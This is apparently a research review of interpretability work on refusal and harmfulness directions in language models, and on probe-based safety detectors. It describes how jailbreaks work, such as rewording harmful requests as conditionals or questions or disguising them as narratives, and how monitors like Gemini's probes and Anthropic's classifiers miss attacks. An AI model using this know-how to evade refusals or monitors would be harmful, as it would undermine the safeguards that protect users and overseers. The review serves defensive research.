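Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, so a harmful instruction that the model accepted lay near other harmful instructions. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, and the same instruction lay near harmless ones that the model accepted. The researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless groups at the last instruction token. In Llama 2,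 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that, of the two directions, only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request.

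A reader of the blog version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction promotes words that express refusal, and that the context determines which ones. In the cake example, then, the model might say "No" because its judgement has not changed, or because the refusal direction promotes that word. The second explanation fits another of their examples, in which adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed "Certainly" to "No". The experiment shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged.

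Other results also suggest that the harmfulness and refusal signals are separate. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. Some attacks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong.

### Do attacks also weaken the perception of harm?

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this with 26 kinds of attack on 352 harmful requests. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one, keeping most of its words and sentence structure. These pairs control for wording much better than two unrelated sets of instructions.

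In most of the models, successful attacks made the hidden state at the end of the request less similar to the harmfulness direction. But the size of this drop in similarity did not predict how well an attack worked. One attack on Qwen1.5 14B caused a comparatively small drop but succeeded about 96 per cent of the time, with one attempt per request.

A drop in cosine similarity to the harmfulness direction doesn't necessarily mean that the harm signal is weaker. Suppose the hidden state for a plain request has a component of 3 units along that direction and 4 units at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so its similarity to the harmfulness direction is 3/5 = 0.6. If an attack adds text that contributes 12 units at right angles to both, the length becomes 13 and the similarity falls to 3/13 = 0.23, although the harmfulness component is still 3 units. Models usually rescale hidden states before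 processing them further, so this dilution could still affect the answer, but it would not mean that the model had failed to detect the harm.

Ball and colleagues also ran a causal test. They calculated the average change that each kind of attack made to the hidden states, then subtracted it while the model processed other successful attacks. In Vicuna 13B, only 2 per cent of those attacks still worked. When they first projected the harmfulness direction out of the subtracted vector, 48 per cent still worked, compared with 66 per cent when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Weakening the harm signal was therefore an important part of the attacks' shared effect in Vicuna. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness direction from the vector raised the share of attacks that still worked only from 5 to 7 per cent.

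In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) help reconcile these results with those of Zhao and colleagues. They measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful attack. The first kind weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal, the second weakened the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and the third weakened both. The second case is puzzling because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. But they measured the signals at only one late layer for this comparison, and a signal there does not necessarily control the answer.

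They also examined the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. Under two of the three kinds of attack, the harm signal became strong again as the model wrote, and under the third it became moderately strong. They concluded that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, but too late to change course. But they had identified this signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so it may partly reflect the topics of those answers.

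### What else affects the decision to refuse?

Models may represent harm and refusal separately because they learn them at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked OLMo-3 7B through training. By the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, the model already had a stable three-dimensional subspace that distinguished moral from neutral content. Later training rotated this subspace by about 40 degrees but did not rebuild it. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent at the end of pretraining, so most of it came from later training.

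Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and copied parts of the hidden states from one request to the other. Copying 16 directions related to morality produced 66 per cent of the effect that copying the whole hidden states had on the model's moral judgement, but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. Most of what influenced refusal therefore lay outside these directions, although with so few pairs the gap between judgement and refusal was not statistically clear. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusals depended on moral content about as broadly as judgements did, with figures of 85 and 79 per cent.

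Reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering, can lose the refusal signal as the reasoning ends. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it to each token of the reasoning. In several poorly protected models, the score for harmful requests rose and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Switching off a small set of attention heads that lowered the score cut the share of harmful requests the models answered to below 10 per cent. The probe's training examples were harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so the high score could reflect recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse.

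The format of a question can also keep the refusal signal low. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge as open-ended questions, without the options. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when it refused the open-ended version in at least six of ten attempts. For the questions it refused that often, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.12 in the open-ended version and 0.04 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 of harmless questions. The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the change.

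Epifantsev and colleagues argue that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. When they switched off the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters, the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. This supports their explanation, but the correct letter still had a probability of about 64 per cent, so these heads are at most part of the cause. The two versions also differ slightly in content, since picking one of four printed answers reveals less than explaining the answer would.

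### Changing only the grammar

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that refusal depends on form. Earlier work had found that models refused fewer harmful requests when these were rephrased as questions about the past. That rephrasing changes both the sentence type and the tense, so Klerings and colleagues tested the two separately, along with other grammatical changes.

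The researchers used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them, all written as commands. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote each request as a statement, a conditional, a noun phrase, and a question in the present, past, future or passive. For example, "Explain how to boil an egg" could become "How is an egg boiled?" in the passive, or "If someone wanted to boil an egg, how would they do it?" as a conditional. They sent every version ten times to 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

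An attack counted as successful if WildGuard, a model that classifies answers, labelled at least one of the ten answers harmful. Its labels matched human judgements on 91.7 per cent of a sample of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, it labelled an answer a refusal when the human did not, so it probably underestimated the number of successful attacks.

All 16 models became less safe when the grammar changed. The conditional was the worst form for every model. Compared with plain commands, it raised the attack success rate within ten attempts by anywhere from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the larger version had the bigger increase in three of the eight model families.

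Allowing ten attempts can make a modest difference look very large. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it is about 10 per cent. A difference of 9 points on a single attempt becomes 55 points over ten. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, because some requests succeed nearly every time and others almost never. But the effect still appears in Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied separately. The worst form raised its attack success rate by 60 points over ten attempts, compared with 24 points when the model gave a single answer, always choosing the most probable next word.

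Counting success over ten attempts is still reasonable, since an attacker can try repeatedly and the researchers allowed the same number for every form. A more serious concern is that the rewording may have changed the meaning. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve it and checked the grammar by hand, but they report no separate check of intent. A conditional can sound more hypothetical than a command, and in the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, indirect questions changed the intent more often than any other rewording. A change in meaning could explain some of the lost refusals, but it would not make the answers safe, since WildGuard still had to classify them as harmful for an attempt to count as a success.

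Two existing defences did not solve the problem. The first trains a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. In Gemma-2 9B, it reduced the gap between commands and the worst form only from 25 to 19 points. The second, circuit breakers, scrambles the model's internal representation of a harmful request. It worked well for commands, but the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals instead of triggering it. Models with circuit breakers also refused more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

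### How much recognition does 70 per cent show?

To test whether the models still recognised the harm, Klerings and colleagues used a simple probe. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a request, then averaged the results over the harmful commands and over the harmless ones to get two centroids. For a new request with average hidden state h, they computed

score = cos(h, harmful centroid) − cos(h, harmless centroid)

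They averaged this score over the layers and classified the request as harmful if the average was zero or more. They trained the probe on 70 per cent of the commands and tested it on the rest in all eight forms. Its accuracy stayed near 70 per cent in every form, although the attack success rate varied greatly. They concluded that the models' representation of harm is stable and that something else must prevent refusal.

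The probe's accuracy of 70 per cent is well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and the test was hard because the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones. However, each test used only 60 requests in each form, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points. Averaging over several splits of the data reduces this uncertainty, but the tests could still have missed small differences between forms.

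Even with these errors, failure to recognise harm can't easily explain the largest effects. Suppose the probe misses 30 of 100 harmful requests, and a change of grammar makes the model answer 71 more of the 100. Then the probe classifies at least 41 of those 71 as harmful.

But the model may not use the information this probe detects. The probe averages over every token, and the different versions of a request share many words. It could stay accurate by detecting the same harmful words in each version, even if the model no longer combined them into a harmful meaning. Zhao and colleagues measured harm at the last token of the instruction, which is a better place to look for the meaning of the whole request. Another useful test would be to ask the models whether each version could cause harm.

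The result shows that some information about harm remains when the grammar changes. It is weaker evidence that the model recognises harm equally well in every form, or that the part of the network that produces refusals receives the same signal.

### Searching for the cause of refusal

Klerings and colleagues next looked for features that respond to grammar and influence refusal. They used sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and a method from *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025). In one example from that paper, a feature for sexual content had the most influence on whether a model refused a request about hugging.

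The method starts with the strength of the refusal signal R, which is the projection of the hidden state at layer 15 onto the refusal direction. The gradient of R, written ∇R, shows how R would respond to small changes in the hidden state at an earlier layer. If a feature has the vector d, then

d·∇R

estimates how much R would rise if the feature became one unit stronger. For example, with ∇R = (0.5, −0.2) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Strengthening this feature slightly would therefore make refusal more likely.

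The researchers averaged this quantity over harmful conditional requests that the model had answered. These requests were close to the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change is most likely to affect the decision. The researchers then compared features on sentences from separate collections of text and kept only those that were more active in commands than in conditionals. They took the 50 highest-ranked features in each of layers 1 to 5 and selected as candidates those whose descriptions mentioned grammar or phrasing.

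The most effective feature was in layer 5, and an AI model had described it as responding to imperative verbs and expressions related to commands. Gemma had answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests that were not commands. When the researchers amplified the feature, Gemma refused all 97. Amplifying three randomly chosen features by the same amount caused refusals in 18 per cent of cases on average, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the result.

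However, the random features are a weak control. The researchers chose the command feature because it was likely to increase the refusal signal. A better control would be features that have an equally strong predicted effect on refusal but are unrelated to grammar.

The feature may also represent more than grammar. The commands in the filter came mostly from television dialogue and discussions among Wikipedia editors, while the conditionals came from another collection, so the two sets could differ in subject as well as form. Several other features that caused refusals had descriptions such as "how to" phrases or requests for information. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, amplifying similar features related to instructions caused refusals in 98 and 97 per cent of cases respectively. If these features represent a request for instructions, they concern what the user wants as well as how the user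 says it.

### A soft AND-gate

Amplifying the command feature also made Gemma refuse 55 per cent of the harmless lookalikes it had answered. The researchers compare the mechanism to a soft AND-gate. A harmful meaning and a command both contribute to the decision to refuse, but a large amount of one can make up for a lack of the other, whereas a strict AND-gate would require both.

For example, suppose the model refuses when a request's total score reaches 10. Harm adds between 0 and 11 points, phrasing the request as a command adds 4, and phrasing it as a conditional adds none. Amplifying the command feature adds 6 points to a conditional request's score.

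| Request | Harm | As a command | As a conditional | Conditional with feature amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 11 | 15, refuses | 11, refuses | 17, refuses |
| Less plainly harmful | 7 | 11, refuses | 7, answers | 13, refuses |
| Harmless but sounds dangerous | 4 | 8, answers | 4, answers | 10, refuses |
| Harmless and slightly suspicious | 2 | 6, answers | 2, answers | 8, answers |
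| Everyday | 0 | 4, answers | 0, answers | 6, answers |

The grammar changes the decision only for the less obviously harmful request. Amplifying the feature causes refusals of both harmful requests and one of the two suspicious ones, which resembles the results for Gemma. The example also shows why a command about an everyday subject doesn't cause a refusal. In a separate test, three other models refused 0 to 1 per cent of 60 clearly harmless everyday requests.

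The reverse intervention had a weaker effect. Gemma initially refused all 100 harmful commands, but answered 23 after the researchers suppressed the command feature. Only 8 of those answers were harmful. The others avoided the harmful part, as when the model turned a request to justify killing older people into a lament for a world without them. In the numerical example, removing the 4 points for a command likewise changes the outcome only for the less plainly harmful request, because the other request's harm score is high enough to cause a refusal by itself.

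This single feature also doesn't account for the whole effect of grammar. Rewriting the harmful commands as conditionals made Gemma answer 24 of them harmfully, three times as many as suppressing the feature did. Other features, or a difference in meaning, may explain the rest.

A command makes refusal more likely but isn't required for it. In tests by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditionals and 98 of the 100 harmful statements, none of which were commands. The researchers suggest that the right syntax is necessary but not sufficient for refusal, yet these results don't support the claim that it is necessary.

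### Biased training data

The researchers suspected that this dependence came from the examples used to train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They examined the last sentence of each English prompt in the training data of Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3. Depending on the model and stage of training, 59 to 87 per cent of these sentences were commands and the rest were questions. About 96 to 97 per cent were in the active voice.

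This imbalance doesn't by itself explain why models refuse commands more often than questions. Most commands in the data are harmless, and the model learns to answer them. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples were also more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data. If a dataset had 100 harmful prompts, half of them commands, and 900 harmless prompts, 80 per cent of them commands, the model would learn to refuse 50 of 770 commands (6 per cent) and 50 of 230 questions (22 per cent). A model that associated refusal with whichever form was refused at the higher rate would therefore refuse questions more often.

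A training experiment by Klerings and colleagues provides better evidence. They started with Llama 3.1 8B before it was trained to follow instructions and trained three versions on a tenth of Tulu-3's first set of training examples. The first was trained without safety examples, the second with safety examples written only as commands, and the third with safety examples in varied grammatical forms. Safety examples made up 1 per cent of the data. The table shows the attack success rate within ten attempts, in per cent.

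| Form of the harmful request | No safety examples | Commands only | Varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Training on commands alone reduced the attack success rate for every grammatical form, but only slightly for conditionals. Varying the grammar of the safety examples reduced the rate for conditionals from 85 to 8 per cent, and also reduced it greatly for nouns and questions. The model's ability to refuse therefore depended strongly on which forms its safety training included.

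The improvement did not extend to plain commands, whose attack success rate rose from 0 to 23 per cent, the highest of the eight forms. The model's highest rate therefore fell from 85 to 23 per cent, although the researchers describe the reduction as from 85 to 8. The average across all eight fell from 41 to about 12 per cent.

Klerings and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise. The safety examples included fewer harmful commands, and most of the other training examples were still harmless commands that the model learned to answer. A larger training set might reduce the problem. Adding the other forms without removing any of the original harmful commands would test whether the model must lose protection in one form to gain it in another.

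The change had little effect on general ability. Compared with the version trained on commands alone, the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.7 to 62.9, while scores for mathematics and following instructions rose slightly. But the researchers did not report how often the retrained models refused harmless requests, so some of the improvement could come from refusing more often in general rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

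## Do detectors that read internal states respond to content or to wording?

Besides relying on a model to refuse harmful requests, developers can run a detector alongside it and block whatever the detector flags. Many detectors are themselves language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of a service. A linear probe is much cheaper because it reuses hidden states that the main model already computes.

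The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total exceeds a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computation required for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

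The probe that Klerings and colleagues used to compare grammatical forms was about 70 per cent accurate in every form, which is too low for a safeguard. Other researchers have reported probes with nearly perfect accuracy, but it can fall sharply when the requests come from a new source.

### From 98 per cent to zero

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap, trained on the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each request. When the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests, the probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time.

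The researchers then trained probes on harmless requests from the Alpaca collection and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other collections. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the seven models, in per cent.

| Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
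| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

The probe on Gemma 3 27B had an accuracy of 0 per cent on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, so it classified every one as harmless. Probes on larger models were not reliably more accurate than those on smaller ones. Probes on earlier layers, and on models without instruction training, also did badly. In three models, they caught between 23 and 47 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

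These figures depend on the threshold. A probe could score harmful requests higher than harmless ones and still miss them all if scores in the new collection were low enough to fall below the threshold. Researchers can check for this with the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy. Their results show that the probes failed as detectors, but the scores may still have contained information about harm.

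The researchers tested whether the original task required any understanding of harm by training a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On familiar data, its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 per cent and was usually above 95. A detector can therefore tell the harmful and harmless collections apart by vocabulary, without using meaning. This makes the probes' high scores weak evidence that they detected harm, though it doesn't prove that they relied on the same words.

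### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

A more direct test removed the harm from the requests. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each harmful request with harmless ones and keep the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The right answer for these cleaned sentences is "harmless", so accuracy here means the share that the probe called harmless. (The paper is confusing on this point, because it first predicts that a probe that understood harm would do worse on cleaned text.)

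For Gemma 3 4B, with AdvBench and Alpaca as the training data, the probe's accuracy fell from 99.0 per cent on the original requests to 24.4 per cent on the cleaned ones, which means it flagged about three-quarters of the harmless sentences. When GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned sentences, accuracy rose to 82.7 per cent. The corresponding figures were 99.5, 20.6 and 96.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and 99.5, 26.4 and 99.8 per cent for Qwen2.5 14B. The researchers conclude that the probes learned typical ways of phrasing instructions instead of harmfulness.

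GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacement words that sounded or looked like the originals, which produced some odd sentences, and the paper describes no check that the cleaned sentences were all harmless. Even so, leftover harmful content is unlikely to explain false alarms on three-quarters of them.

The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. Language models wrote both the paraphrases and most of Alpaca, so the probe may have recovered only because the paraphrases resembled the harmless training data. The researchers also did not paraphrase the original harmful requests, so we don't know whether the probe would still have flagged them, which would mean it was responding at least partly to content, or called them harmless, which would make rewording a way to evade it. The experiment shows that familiar phrasing can cause false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often the probe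 misses harmful requests in new phrasing.

Individual words also caused false alarms. XSTest, a set of test questions, includes harmless ones with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of these questions.

The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them directly whether a request was harmful. Three models were right between 96.5 and 100 per cent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes' failures on HarmBench and AdvBench therefore don't mean that the models failed to recognise the harm. But the researchers did not ask the models about the cleaned sentences, so the models might have made some of the same mistakes as the probes on those.

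### Questions, commands and confounded training data

A probe can be perfect in training and useless afterwards. For example, if every harmful request in the training data is a question and every harmless one is a command, a detector of harm and a detector of questions would give the same answers throughout training.

| Request | In the training data? | Detector of harm | Detector of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
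| Harmful question | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Harmless command | Yes | Passes it | Passes it |
| Harmful command | No | Flags it | Passes it |
| Harmless question | No | Passes it | Flags it |

Both detectors score 100 per cent in training, but the detector of questions misses every harmful command and flags every harmless question. Testing on held-out training data would not reveal the problem, because there too all the harmful requests are questions and none of the harmless ones are.

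Which property a probe learns depends partly on how strongly each one affects the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has one number for harm, which is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and one for sentence type, which is 2 for questions and −2 for commands. The harmful training requests are all at (1, 2) and the harmless ones at (−1, −2). A probe that uses the difference between these averages, (2, 4), computes

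score = 2 × harm + 4 × sentence type

and flags a request if the score is above 0. A harmful command scores 2 − 8 = −6 and passes, while a harmless question scores −2 + 8 = 6 and is a false alarm.

If the training data contained equal numbers of all four kinds of request, sentence type would cancel out, as topic did in the balanced formality vector, and the probe would respond only to harm. The model and its hidden states are the same with either training set. Harm could be detected from those states all along, but nothing in the first training set taught the probe to separate it from sentence type.

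The data used by Wang and colleagues probably have some of this problem, although the paper doesn't count questions and commands. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". Probes trained on these two sets had near-zero accuracy on AdvBench, which consists of commands, as one would expect from a detector of questions.

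But sentence type can't be the whole explanation. Dolly contains many questions, yet the same probes passed at least 89 per cent of it. In the cleaning experiment with Gemma, both AdvBench and Alpaca consisted mainly of commands, so the probe must have used something else to distinguish them, such as recurring phrases.

The training data used by Klerings and colleagues avoid this confound. All the requests were commands, and the harmless ones resembled the harmful ones, so sentence type and alarming vocabulary were less useful for telling them apart. This would explain why their probe was less accurate on familiar data but more stable when the grammar changed. However, the two studies also used different models, layers and tokens, and Klerings and colleagues changed the grammar of requests from one collection, whereas Wang and colleagues switched to new collections. A fair test would change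 only the training data.

### How common are these shortcuts?

Larger studies confirm that ordinary tests overestimate how well probes work. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 collections of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text. It trained a probe on all but one collection, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. In four models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher when the training and test data came from the same collections.

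The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to see what the probes relied on. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most important features were shortcuts tied to particular collections. A classifier could identify a text's collection from the hidden states with 96.6 per cent accuracy, so they contained plenty of information for such shortcuts. The subspace that identified the collection partly overlapped with the one relevant to safety, so projecting out the first would probably remove some of the second, as with the two overlapping directions in the earlier example.

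*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same method to 29 collections. Its best probe, which gave some tokens more weight than others, had an average AUC of 0.918 on unseen collections, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. This drop is much smaller than the collapse Wang and colleagues found. One reason may be that 28 collections are more varied than two, and another is that AUC is unaffected by badly placed thresholds.

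Accuracy varied widely across the unseen collections, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 0.30, compared with only about 0.01 in ordinary tests. The choice of collection affected accuracy more than the design of the probe did. The paper concludes that the probes learned a mixture of the user's intent and the surface features of their training data.

### Changing only the training data

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) provides the best evidence that matched examples change what a probe responds to. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other text that a model reads while working for a user. A probe can check this text and send anything suspicious to a slower detector.

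The researchers first showed that the standard test for these probes is too easy. A classifier given only the lengths of the texts and their position in the conversation had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98, without using the model. When the researchers compared each attack with the same conversation without the injected instructions, or with harmless text in the same format, ordinary probes flagged most of the harmless versions.

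They then added such harmless versions to the training data and changed nothing else. In six open models, false alarms on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80 per cent to 4–27 per cent, and false alarms on harmless text that looked like an injection fell from 92–98 per cent to 3–16 per cent. With a threshold based on normal traffic, the probes also caught more of the attacks that had fooled the model, a median of 95 per cent compared with 91 per cent without the extra examples.

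These results are for applications that the training data covered. In new applications, false alarms remained rare, but the share of attacks the probes caught depended on the model and the threshold. The matched examples also improved a filter that read only the text, so their benefit isn't limited to probes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes for harmful requests on XSTest, which pairs each kind of harmless question with harmful questions that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person. Tsatsos trained the probes on seven groups of these questions and tested them on an eighth. For comparison, he also trained classifiers that saw only words or short sequences of letters. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text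 classifier's, so they had found something in the hidden states that the text classifiers missed.

The advantage was less reliable on 2,474 requests from other sources, where it ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 per cent of requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Matching the vocabulary in training therefore reduced the probes' dependence on alarming words but did not eliminate it. XSTest has only 450 questions, and a larger set might work better.

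Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after a developer trains the model further. He trained probes on four base models and used them unchanged on two later versions of each. In the later versions, the direction from harmless to harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation of 30 degrees would by itself leave cos 30° ≈ 87 per cent of the separation along the old direction, which is often enough to rank requests correctly. The probes' AUC never fell by more than 0.015, so a developer may not need to train a new probe for every version.

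### Gemini's probes and the problem of length

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble the everyday work of programmers and security experts. The researchers therefore included harmless security questions in the training data, such as how a past data breach happened, and harmless conversations that resembled gradual attacks. Security experts labelled the short requests.

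The researchers didn't train most of their probes on long inputs, because that made training cost 22 times as much. But they tested all of them on inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a short request with computer code. The harmful request is the same as in a short input, so a detector that responds to content should still flag it.

A simple linear probe fails this test because it averages its scores over all the tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags averages above 0. The probe flags a 200-token request containing the passage, because the average is (200 − 180) / 200 = 0.1, but misses the same passage in a 20,000-token request, where the average is (200 − 19,980) / 20,000 ≈ −0.99.

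Taking the highest score instead of the average would solve this problem, but a long harmless text would then be more likely to produce a stray high score. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless inputs. As a compromise, the researchers selected for further tests a probe that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

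The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions to detect attacks. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Test | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| False alarms on long inputs | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
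| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks in long inputs | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe handles long inputs well, even though its training included no long examples. The last row is the closest test to rewording. Another model rewrote each short attack as a natural part of a story, and an automated judge checked that the resulting answers were still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5 per cent of the rewritten attacks, five times its rate for short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7 per cent, more than twice its rate for short attacks. Both detectors therefore depended on wording, the probe more than Gemini.

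The number of missed attacks also depends on where the researchers set the threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and a service has many harmless users. A lower threshold would catch more of the rewritten attacks but cause more false alarms.

The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8 per cent of requests to Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone and cost roughly one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers concede that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

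### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a similar combination to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system used separate language models to check the user's input and Claude's output. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this system refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. Attackers later got past this kind of system by disguising harmful material so that neither the input nor the output looked harmful by itself.

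Cunningham and colleagues describe the newer system, which judges the request and the answer together. In a comparison of language-model classifiers, people paid to find weaknesses found 13 serious ones in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 attempts against the new one. The researchers counted a weakness as serious if it let one strategy get detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

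The researchers then added a linear probe that reads all of Claude's layers and produces a score for each token as Claude writes. Training it is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with the same innocent introduction to chemistry as a harmless one, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that introduction as suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted the training error at each position t by

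weight = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7, 0.7 and 98.7 per cent. The probe can therefore call the first two harmless at almost no cost, even if the exchange as a whole is harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting severely punishes a single confident false alarm.

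The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose earlier attempts were not in the training data. At a threshold that flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it missed about 1.4 per cent of the attacks. This was almost as good as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did, which suggests that it responded partly to the subject. The two also made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

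In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the language model. The researchers ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it affect users, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. They compare this with the first system's 0.38 per cent, but their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073 per cent, so the new design accounts for little of that difference. The saving in computing power is much clearer, as the final system needed about one-fortieth as much as a single language model that checked every exchange.

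Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system and found one serious weakness. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the version without a probe. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up about 1.7, so finding only one doesn't show that the probe made the system safer. The result suggests that the final system, which uses much less compute, is not substantially weaker. No strategy got detailed answers to all eight questions.

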